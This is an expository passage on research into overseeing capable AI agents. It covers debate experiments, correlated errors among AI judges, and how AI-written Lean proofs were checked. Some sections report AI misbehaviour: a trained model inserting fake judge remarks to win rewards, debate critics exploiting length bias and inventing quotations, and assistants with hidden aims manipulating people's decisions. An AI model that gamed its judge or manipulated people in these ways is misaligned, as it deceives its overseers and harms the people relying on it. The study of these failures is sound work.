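The single adviser changed people's minds from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. The debate corrected slightly fewer of the people who were wrong, but misled far fewer of those who were right. The single adviser also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than the debate did, from 58 to 68.

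The 57.6% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 92 answers, of which 53 were right, and guessing would give about 46. But another 232 people read a debate and answered again before a group discussion. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. The gain was smaller than in the first group, but 59% is clearly better than guessing.

Judges' confidence after a debate was also useful, since about 74% of those who put it at 75 or more were right. A principal could act on these confident judgments and look for other evidence in the remaining cases. However, when people discussed a debate with one another, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

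Voting worked better than discussion. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority vote as its answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. If three people are each right 59% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 63% of the time, so most of the groups' advantage over individuals may come from averaging out individual mistakes.

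Debate helped some AI judges and made others worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller Google model, fell from 72% to 48%. Instructing models to start with a true or false general belief also gave mixed results, and voting did not significantly improve results.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks, and the stronger models probably knew most of these facts already. The small models might have been too weak to evaluate the arguments, but that explanation fits the human results only loosely, since people were presumably also far behind the debaters and still benefited.

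### Judges who already have an opinion

A principal often has views about a subject without being able to judge an expert in it. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Experts had labelled the claims true or false by checking them against scientific articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had reference sources to cite. The participants could question it. They had no specialist training, but got about 62% right beforehand.

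Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, which used a single adviser. People with mainstream beliefs were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Their difference was smaller mainly because they did better than the mainstream group after consultancy, while the two groups were almost equally accurate after debate.

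As in Carro and colleagues' experiment, adding an opponent mainly protected people who were already right. Among participants with mainstream beliefs, 23% of consultancy sessions turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates. A judge with strong opinions can therefore still benefit from a debate. But these opinions were about a topic that had been in the news for years, whereas a hospital manager may have no opinion about how to estimate drug clearance.

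### What beating a single adviser establishes

Consultancy is easy to beat because its adviser is wrong half the time, and so is anyone who always believes the adviser. Someone who always believed an agent with 95% accuracy would be right 95% of the time.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges were right 84% of the time when a single adviser (consultancy) argued for the truth, 37% when it argued for the falsehood, and 70% after a debate. If people responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would judge more accurately with consultancy than with debate once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, debate would make them less accurate on average than consultancy.

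The comparison does show that an opponent makes people much harder to mislead. Adding one raises the judge's accuracy from 37% to 70% when the agent is wrong, but lowers it from 84% to 70% when the agent is right. This trade-off is worthwhile if accepting a bad plan does much more harm than rejecting a good one, as it may with a drug that can destroy a patient's hearing.

Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern with AI judges when the adviser chose which answer to defend. A judge that heard only the adviser was equally convinced whether the adviser's choice was right or wrong. When an opponent replied, the judge accepted slightly fewer right choices and rejected many more wrong ones.

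*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people learned whether to trust an AI adviser when they saw the right answers, but did not learn this from conversation alone. Participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with the adviser. The questions had definite answers, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right. When participants weren't told the answers, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they saw the right answer after each conversation, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and the one that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time.

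### Whether 57.6% is enough

Suppose an agent is right on 95% of two-way questions, and a judge who reads a debate is right 57.6% of the time, whichever answer is correct. When the judge rejects the agent's answer, the agent is right about 93% of the time. A hospital that let this judge overrule the agent would mostly be rejecting correct advice. With the best voting result, 65.3%, the agent would still be right in 91% of the cases where the group rejected its answer.

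If about 70 people were each right 57.6% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. But people who read the same debate may all be misled by the same argument.

A weak judge is more useful for comparing agents over many answers than for deciding about one. If one agent is right 95% of the time and another 70%, this judge would approve about 57% of the first agent's answers and 53% of the second's. Reliably detecting that difference takes roughly 2,700 judgments of each agent, which is too many for a hospital choosing a dosing plan but not for a developer using an AI judge to train a model. The comparison assumes that the judge's mistakes don't favour either agent.

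### Training a model by debate

Developers often train a model by rewarding answers that an AI judge accepts. The model can then learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of improving its answers, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent could prevent this. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge, and used the answer key only to measure progress. The gap in ability between the two models was modest, as the judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself and the trained model reached about 75%.

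In Kenton and colleagues' baseline version, the judge saw only the model's solution. The model soon learned to add remarks written as if they came from the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such tricks. The judge's checking became shorter and more superficial, and the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, slightly above the baseline's 72.6% but below the 77.3% of a model trained with the answer key. It then held steady instead of falling. That stability matters more when there is no answer key, because the developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

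However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. Limiting criticisms to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, training by debate will probably teach the players to exploit the judge. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, although the solver also used capital letters and accusations.

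In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this accurately. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. A principal who can't recognise a good argument could face the same difficulty, even with a very capable and honest second agent.

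### A private adviser for the judge

A second AI system can also help by warning people, without arguing for the opposite answer. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions with an AI assistant that sometimes had a hidden aim, such as getting them to hire the weaker candidate or choose a fund with high fees. For half the participants, another AI system, the "warden", read the conversation and could send them private warnings, but it couldn't block or change anything.

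Assistants with a hidden aim succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, even though the warden was a weaker model than the assistant. The researchers designed each task so that they knew which choice was best. The participants also had much of the information they needed, such as the candidates' profiles, so the assistant's advantage was more in persuasion than in specialist knowledge.

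The warden also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the investment task, for example, it sometimes treated honest advice to maximise the expected return as possible manipulation. If all bad decisions are equally harmful, a warden with these effects improves decisions overall only when more than about one assistant in five has a hidden aim. Some of these failures may have been harmless, because in a task about access to files, people who turned down an honest request often offered narrower access instead.

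A warden may be able to recognise pressure or evasive answers without knowing any pharmacology. But if an agent honestly and calmly makes a mistake about kidney function, the warden would have to know the subject to catch it, because nothing in the agent's manner would reveal it.

### One missing field at a time

None of these experiments varied how many fields a question required. Each question depended on one text, subject or skill that the judge lacked, even when the full set of questions covered many fields. Carro and colleagues chose ten topics, but each participant judged a single claim about one of them. Bowman and colleagues drew exam questions from many subjects, but a specialist in the right subject could have answered each one. The results therefore show how well people and models judge when a suitable specialist exists but isn't available, not whether they can spot an error that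 arises only from combining several fields.

These experiments also can't directly show what happens when the agent has no peer, because the researchers always needed a known answer. At best, researchers can widen the gap between judge and agent and look for a trend. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and others that did this with AI systems in four games. Debate was the most successful form of oversight for a given gap, but every form succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

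Breadth would be easier to test, because today's specialists could prepare the cases together. They could plant an ordinary pharmacological mistake in some dosing plans and, in others, an assumption that crosses two fields, like the three-day window. Pharmacologists, statisticians and people with neither background would then judge debates about both kinds of plan. If debate helped the specialists find the first kind of mistake but not the second, even when the debaters understood both equally well, breadth itself would be an obstacle.

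## Measurements of what agreement between checkers is worth

A principal who can't weigh the arguments in a debate can ask several AI systems for a verdict and follow the majority. This takes no knowledge of the subject, and averaging the judgments of people who had read the same debate helped. The benefit with AI checkers depends on how often they make the same mistakes, which researchers have measured for hundreds of models.

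### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and their mistakes are independent. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), for a total of 3p² − 2p³. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time with three voters and about 98% with nine.

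If the voters all make the same mistakes, as Goldman's guru and his followers do, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many voters there are. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes three AI trading signals that made nearly the same mistakes. Each was right about 60% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time, but it was right only 59.9% of the time.

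Partial overlap between models' errors also limits how accurate a committee can be. Suppose 5% of questions mislead most models. A majority vote of a thousand models will get nearly all of those questions wrong. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that when errors overlap in this way, the error rate of even a very large committee stays above zero. A simple majority may then be the wrong rule. For example, a hospital that fears overdoses more than delays might do better to require eight approvals out of nine.

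### The effective number of votes

To measure the overlap, researchers mark each answer as right (0) or wrong (1) and calculate the correlation between two models' marks. The correlation is 0 if one model's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both fail on exactly the same questions. For a panel of k models whose errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of votes is

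k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where interviewing five members of one household gives less information than interviewing five strangers. If one vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. The average of k votes with pairwise correlation r has variance (v/k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r). Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

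In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. Each model labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models like these would hardly have helped, because at that correlation a panel can't be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

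The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine models with the same individual abilities but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, so roughly one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong. With independent errors, about one in 5,000 would have been wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

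The task probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. The "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and on some pairs the people were badly split, so a model could be marked wrong for a defensible reading. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their mistakes were seeing a contradiction where most people didn't, so the models may simply have shared a broader idea of what counts as one. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, and 2.0 votes on a different task with more clear-cut answers, choosing the better of two responses.

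All these tasks offer two or three possible answers, and an ordinary reader can do them. The overlap could be larger or smaller when the models review something like a dosing plan.

A panel can also be reliable when its votes are worth only a few independent ones. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had AI judges at Amazon decide whether a product's description supported a claim about it, for example that a laptop stand is silver. They combined seven models with three sets of instructions to make 21 judges, whose errors had a correlation of 0.36, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Yet the majority did better than any single judge, and an expert who reviewed 100 of the unanimous verdicts found no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far better than one in eleven. The judges could read the description, so probably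 few questions could mislead them all.

### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

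Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They studied 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance alone. The researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance from the agreement they observed, then divided by the largest possible difference. They compared each model only with models from other developers.

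*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When several of them got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer. A Colombian lawyer could have recognised it, but a client who only counted votes could not have known which model was right.

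Overlapping errors also distort the marks that one AI system gives another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Weaker models scored too high because mistakes they shared with the marking model counted as correct, while stronger models scored too low because they lost marks when they were right and the key was wrong. A principal who uses an older, well-understood model to check a more capable agent should therefore expect the older model to reject some of the agent's correct answers.

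Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. The models had to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one model | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
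| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Adding the five small models to the six strong ones doubled the effective number of votes, because weak and strong models fail on different questions. The majority became slightly more accurate but remained less accurate than the three best models alone. The effective number of votes measures how much separate evidence a panel supplies, not how good that evidence is. Hossain and colleagues warn against using this number to predict the accuracy of a majority.

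Counting each judge's vote as a separate observation can mislead a principal who uses a panel to compare two agents. Hossain and colleagues had ten AI judges compare two sets of responses on 100 items, and repeated this with many different selections of items. On one kind of item, counting the 1,000 votes separately made one set look significantly better in 28% of selections where a test that treated each item as one observation found no significant difference.

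The overlap is larger still in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, three models count for about 1.2 independent votes. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises one good forecaster will usually surprise the others. But it still makes testing one AI forecaster against another harder, because such a test needs a rival with different knowledge.

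### What happens as individual mistakes disappear

*Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, divides an AI system's errors into those it shares with other systems and those unique to it. It assumes that progress removes the unique errors faster, citing Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues.

As systems improve, a second opinion can catch a smaller share of an agent's errors if shared errors fall more slowly than random ones. As an invented example, suppose every system fails on the same 2% of questions, and each also fails independently at random on 8% of the rest. Assume for simplicity that each question has only one possible wrong answer. An agent is then wrong about 9.8% of the time, and a second system repeats about 27% of its errors. If progress cuts the shared failures to 1.5% and the random ones to 1%, the agent is wrong only about 2.5% of the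 time, but the second system repeats about 61% of its errors.

The principal is better off in the second case, because the share of all answers that are wrong and go unnoticed has fallen from 2.6% to 1.5%. But the two systems now rarely disagree, and most of the remaining errors cause no disagreement. How rarely they disagree is therefore the wrong measure of the agent's safety.

### Whether hard questions explain the overlap

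Two models can both get a question wrong simply because it is hard, just as two students who have never met can both fail the hardest question in an exam. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues did not account for question difficulty. When Jo and colleagues accounted for it, much of the extra agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

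Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same falsehood, they all fail the question and it looks hard. The researchers demonstrate this problem by changing which models they use to estimate difficulty. When they used only OpenAI's models, those models seemed to have almost no similarity beyond what difficulty explained. The similarity reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the data can't settle which explanation is correct.

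Kohli measured difficulty independently of the models, by how much the 100 people disagreed about each pair of sentences. On the main task, difficulty explained 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. That suggests the models share blind spots that difficulty doesn't explain, at least on tasks like this one.

Someone deciding how far to trust two checkers' agreement hardly needs to know why they fail on the same questions, because their agreement on those questions is falsely reassuring whatever the cause. The cause does affect the remedy. If the models learned the same falsehood from the same websites, a checker with different training could catch it, but if the question is too hard for everyone, people would need more research or a new measurement to answer it.

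### Two checkers and one false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, look at what happens when two checkers each decide whether a claim is true. If the first accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second accepts a share p₂, and r is the correlation between these errors, then the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

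The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second comes from the correlation. If each checker accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, that rises to 4.2%.

A common precaution is to take the second checker from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families. Their checkers were simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both checkers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

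The formula explains why the benefit is so small. In the example with two 10% error rates, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the overlap from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates with the same correlation would reduce it to 2.0%. Individual pairs of models varied far more than the averages, from 0.5% to 29%, so a principal learns much more by testing the actual pair on claims with known answers than by asking who made the models.

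### Contradictions that need no answer key

When nobody knows the answers, a principal can still catch some shared errors by asking checkers about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A checker that accepts both, when asked about them separately, must be wrong about one. If two checkers each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, and the principal can know this without knowing any arithmetic.

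Suppose two checkers judge 100 such pairs, and in ten of them both accept the false claim. In six of those ten, they also both accept the true claim, and the contradiction reveals the error. In the other four, they both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look the same as correct ones.

The proportion of shared errors this method catches varies widely. On three of the datasets, after Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes too often, it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' own answers. It caught far fewer when the checker was a classifier trained on both claims in each pair, because this training discourages contradictions. The method could also catch fewer errors in an AI agent trained to be consistent, since the agent would contradict itself less but might be wrong just as often.

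A hospital manager could ask two agents, in separate conversations, whether a patient's drug clearance will stay within 10% of today's level for three days, and whether it will move outside that range. An agent that says yes to both hasn't thought about it properly. But if both agents assume that kidney function is stable, they will answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and the manager will learn nothing. The manager must also write each pair so that exactly one claim is true. Otherwise, accepting both no longer proves that the agents share an error.

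Hospital staff could then first review the claims that both checkers accept with the least confidence. With the first type of classifier, Gorbett and colleagues found that 23% of the least confident tenth of agreed claims were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. However, people had to supply correct answers to train those classifiers, and staff would still miss false claims that both checkers accept confidently.

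### A vote from a different kind of evidence

If AI judges share blind spots, one vote could come from something other than a judge's opinion. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, tried this with computer programs. Seven AI judges read 3,241 programs and voted on whether each was correct, and a full set of tests determined the right answers. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests.

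In one case, a program had to count the n-digit whole numbers that start or end with 1. For two or more digits, it used the formula 18 × 10ⁿ⁻². This is right, but four of the seven judges rejected it, one of them after making a mistake in its own derivation. The verdict was reversed after running the program in tests showed that it gave the right numbers.

Across all the programs, the panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%, averaged over the choice of judge who lost their vote, while the effective number of votes stayed at about 2.6. The whole improvement came from the 16% of programs on which the judges had split four to three, because changing one vote can't overturn a larger majority. Accuracy on those programs rose by 11 percentage points. In two further experiments, the gains on similarly close votes were 10 points with a larger panel and 23 points with harder problems.

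But 370 of the panel's 569 wrong verdicts had won by more than one vote, so the tests could not overturn them. It would have been better not to weigh the tests against the judges' votes, because the fifth of the tests that Shu used was right 87.6% of the time by itself, more often than any version of the panel that Shu tried.

These tests could miss a fault, but they had the unusual advantage of never rejecting a correct program, because they were part of the full set that defined the right answer. A blood test can make both kinds of error. Even so, if a measured drug level contradicts six agreeing agents, the hospital should investigate the disagreement instead of counting the measurement as one vote against six.

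### Specialists who only rule things out

Human specialists are another source of different evidence, but each can judge only part of what a broad agent does. To use this limited knowledge, Yin and colleagues propose asking a randomly chosen specialist only whether the answer lies in their own field. They also give a formula for the agent's accuracy.

Let A be the agent's accuracy on questions with K possible answers, and suppose a specialist has correctly excluded one wrong answer. If the agent is right, it has certainly avoided the excluded answer. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers. The excluded answer is equally likely to be any of these, so the agent has avoided it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). The overall share of questions on which the agent avoids the excluded answer is therefore

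q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives the estimate (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options and an agent that is right 80% of the time, q is 0.8 + 0.2 × 2/3, or about 93.3%. The hospital would observe 93.3% and calculate 3 × 0.933 − 2, or about 80%.

The multiplication by 3 also triples any sampling error in q. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of full answers takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions. Here that ratio is 1 + 2/0.8, or 3.5, so 1,050 exclusions give the same precision as 300 full answers. The ratio rises quickly with more options and a weaker agent. With 16 options and an agent that is right 20% of the time, 71 exclusions are needed to replace one full answer. If the hospital can also get a few full answers, it can combine both kinds of evidence and give more weight to the more precise one.

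Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing sets of questions, including one that asks which category of disease a medical abstract is about. On that set, the exclusions gave an estimate of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary answers. They also used exclusions to choose between designs for AI agents, and the chosen designs did better than hand-built ones. But they produced the exclusions from the answer keys instead of asking specialists, so every simulated specialist was right every time.

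### What the method needs from the list and the specialists

The formula works only if the right answer is on the list. Suppose the patient has a disease that belongs to none of the four specialties. Any specialist will truthfully say that it isn't theirs, and the agent, which must pick one of the four, will be wrong. But it will still avoid the excluded answer three times out of four. If every question were like this, the formula would give 3 × 0.75 − 2 = 0.25, so an agent that was always wrong would seem to be right 25% of the time.

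Each option also needs its own specialist, and the hospital has to choose among them at random. If it always asks whoever is least busy, and that is usually the dermatologist, it will mostly learn that patients with chest pain don't have a skin disease. Any competent agent avoids diagnosing one, so q and the estimate will both be close to 100%. Where fields overlap, two specialists may both claim a disease, or each may leave it to the other.

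Finally, specialists have to be right about their own fields. Suppose they wrongly reject one in ten of the cases that belong to them and make no other mistakes. If these mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, an agent that is right 80% of the time will appear to be right 73% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time will appear to be right only 86% of the time. The better agent loses more because it more often gives the correct answer that the specialist has rejected. If the agent knows more than any specialist, the method will partly measure how often the specialists are wrong. The method can also overrate an agent. If the agent and a specialist have learned the same mistake from a textbook, both will reject the correct answer, and the agent will get credit for its mistake.

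Yin and colleagues suggest that exclusions could help with less tidy problems, such as a fault in a large piece of software, where each engineer can say whether the fault is in their own component. Exclusions could even help with a dosing plan that no single person can judge. Suppose the hospital knows the plan has harmed patients, and the pharmacologist, the statistician and the software engineer each correctly say that their part is sound. The fault must then lie in how the parts fit together, provided someone has listed that possibility. But if the hospital doesn't yet know of any harm, the same three statements will look like approval of the whole plan.

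## How the work of AI systems has been checked in practice

Outside the laboratory, people seldom have an answer key for the work an AI system gives them. How well they can check it depends mostly on the kind of work. A computer can check every step of a suitably written proof, and programmers can test at least part of what a program does. With an architect's design or a philosophy paper, someone has to judge the work themselves.

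### What a proof checker settles

A *formal proof* spells out every step so that a small, trusted computer program can check it. Lean is the most popular such program among mathematicians. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that the check goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Until recently, people had to turn ordinary proofs into formal ones by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI agents had written in 11 days.

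Nobody has to read those lines, but a person still has to decide whether the formal statement says what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A person could easily write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but Lean includes 0 among them, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as properly written.

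An error that makes the formal statement too easy is more dangerous than one that makes it false, since no proof of a false statement should pass. If a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only exponents divisible by four, Lean would accept a proof of that case, which Fermat himself settled in the seventeenth century.

Lean itself can also contain mistakes. In 2026 its developers dealt with a bug that could have made it accept a false proof, and an AI system trained to satisfy the checker might learn to exploit such bugs. The mathematician behind Xena still considers a Lean check valuable evidence, once people have compared the statements and made sure that the code runs. Running the code can be difficult. When Anthropic asked him to look at the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he could check the proof only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor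 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an internal model had produced them from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half were unverified on release. About 45% came with Lean code, but for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered more, but a client who saw a Lean file beside a paper could easily assume it did, and only a mathematician who reads Lean would discover the mistake.

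Missing Lean code isn't necessarily a bad sign either. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a step so obvious that he didn't mention it when he published the full proof. The step is that a computer can quickly combine the results of some quick calculations. Proving this in Lean is very complicated, because someone has to describe how an idealised computer would do it. When OpenAI released its proof that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory, it included no Lean code, but it added the code within days.

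### Whether the theorem is the one people wanted

Suppose you have a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives positions for three switches, and you satisfy it by putting at least one of them in its given position. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles that number. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that any method of solving all such puzzles with n switches needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

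Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he hadn't verified the proof but considered the hypothesis "toast". Besides the Lean file, he had as evidence a refutation from Anthropic and simpler follow-up proofs posted by the theorists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. Someone who can rebuild an argument in a simpler form has probably understood it, so the follow-up proofs are better evidence than two more endorsements would have been.

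*OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes how the official review began. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead it, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. OpenAI didn't pay them or ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. It would be hard to find better-qualified reviewers than the people who proposed the hypothesis, yet Impagliazzo found the first version of the proof completely unreadable. The group produced a clearer version before the release and planned a fully readable proof, an online review meeting by the end of the year and one in person in 2027.

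*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, by Stefan Szeider of TU Wien, confirms that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though for a slightly slower method than the one in the original paper. It does not assess the proof. Szeider also found that the original method tries every setting when a puzzle has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, so it saves no time on any puzzle a computer could store. The refutation overturns a basic assumption of the field, but a company that had ordered faster scheduling software would have gained nothing from it. A Lean check would not have revealed this, because Lean checks only the statement it receives.

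The review of OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory depended even more on knowledge of the field. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof shows that a version of it is mathematically well defined. Five theoretical and mathematical physicists reviewed the proof: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, while the reviewers had to find out whether "the theorem proved is the one announced".

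OpenAI's original formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Someone who knew Lean but no physics could have confirmed that the original theorem followed from its definitions, but would probably have checked no further.

The committee was also short of time. It had held back OpenAI's material while reviewing it, which caused controversy. On 25 November it released everything it still had, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems. It also offered to look at other people's work on the theory, but couldn't promise to review every submission.

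The formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, started from a human proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes that proof as roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Over 24 days, staff of the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean. They found a flaw that human readers had missed in a published argument for a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports the flaw and proves the theorem by another route. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) points out that the theorem itself is true.

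Here too people have to check the definitions. About 5,600 lines of code define the groups on the classification's list. In November, the mathematician behind Xena had not met anyone who said they had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. He thinks by far the strongest evidence for the formal statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is evidence against some mistakes. If a wrong definition had left a group off the list, the statement that the list is complete would be false, and the proof should have failed. But if a definition were too broad and let in extra groups, the statement would be easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof.

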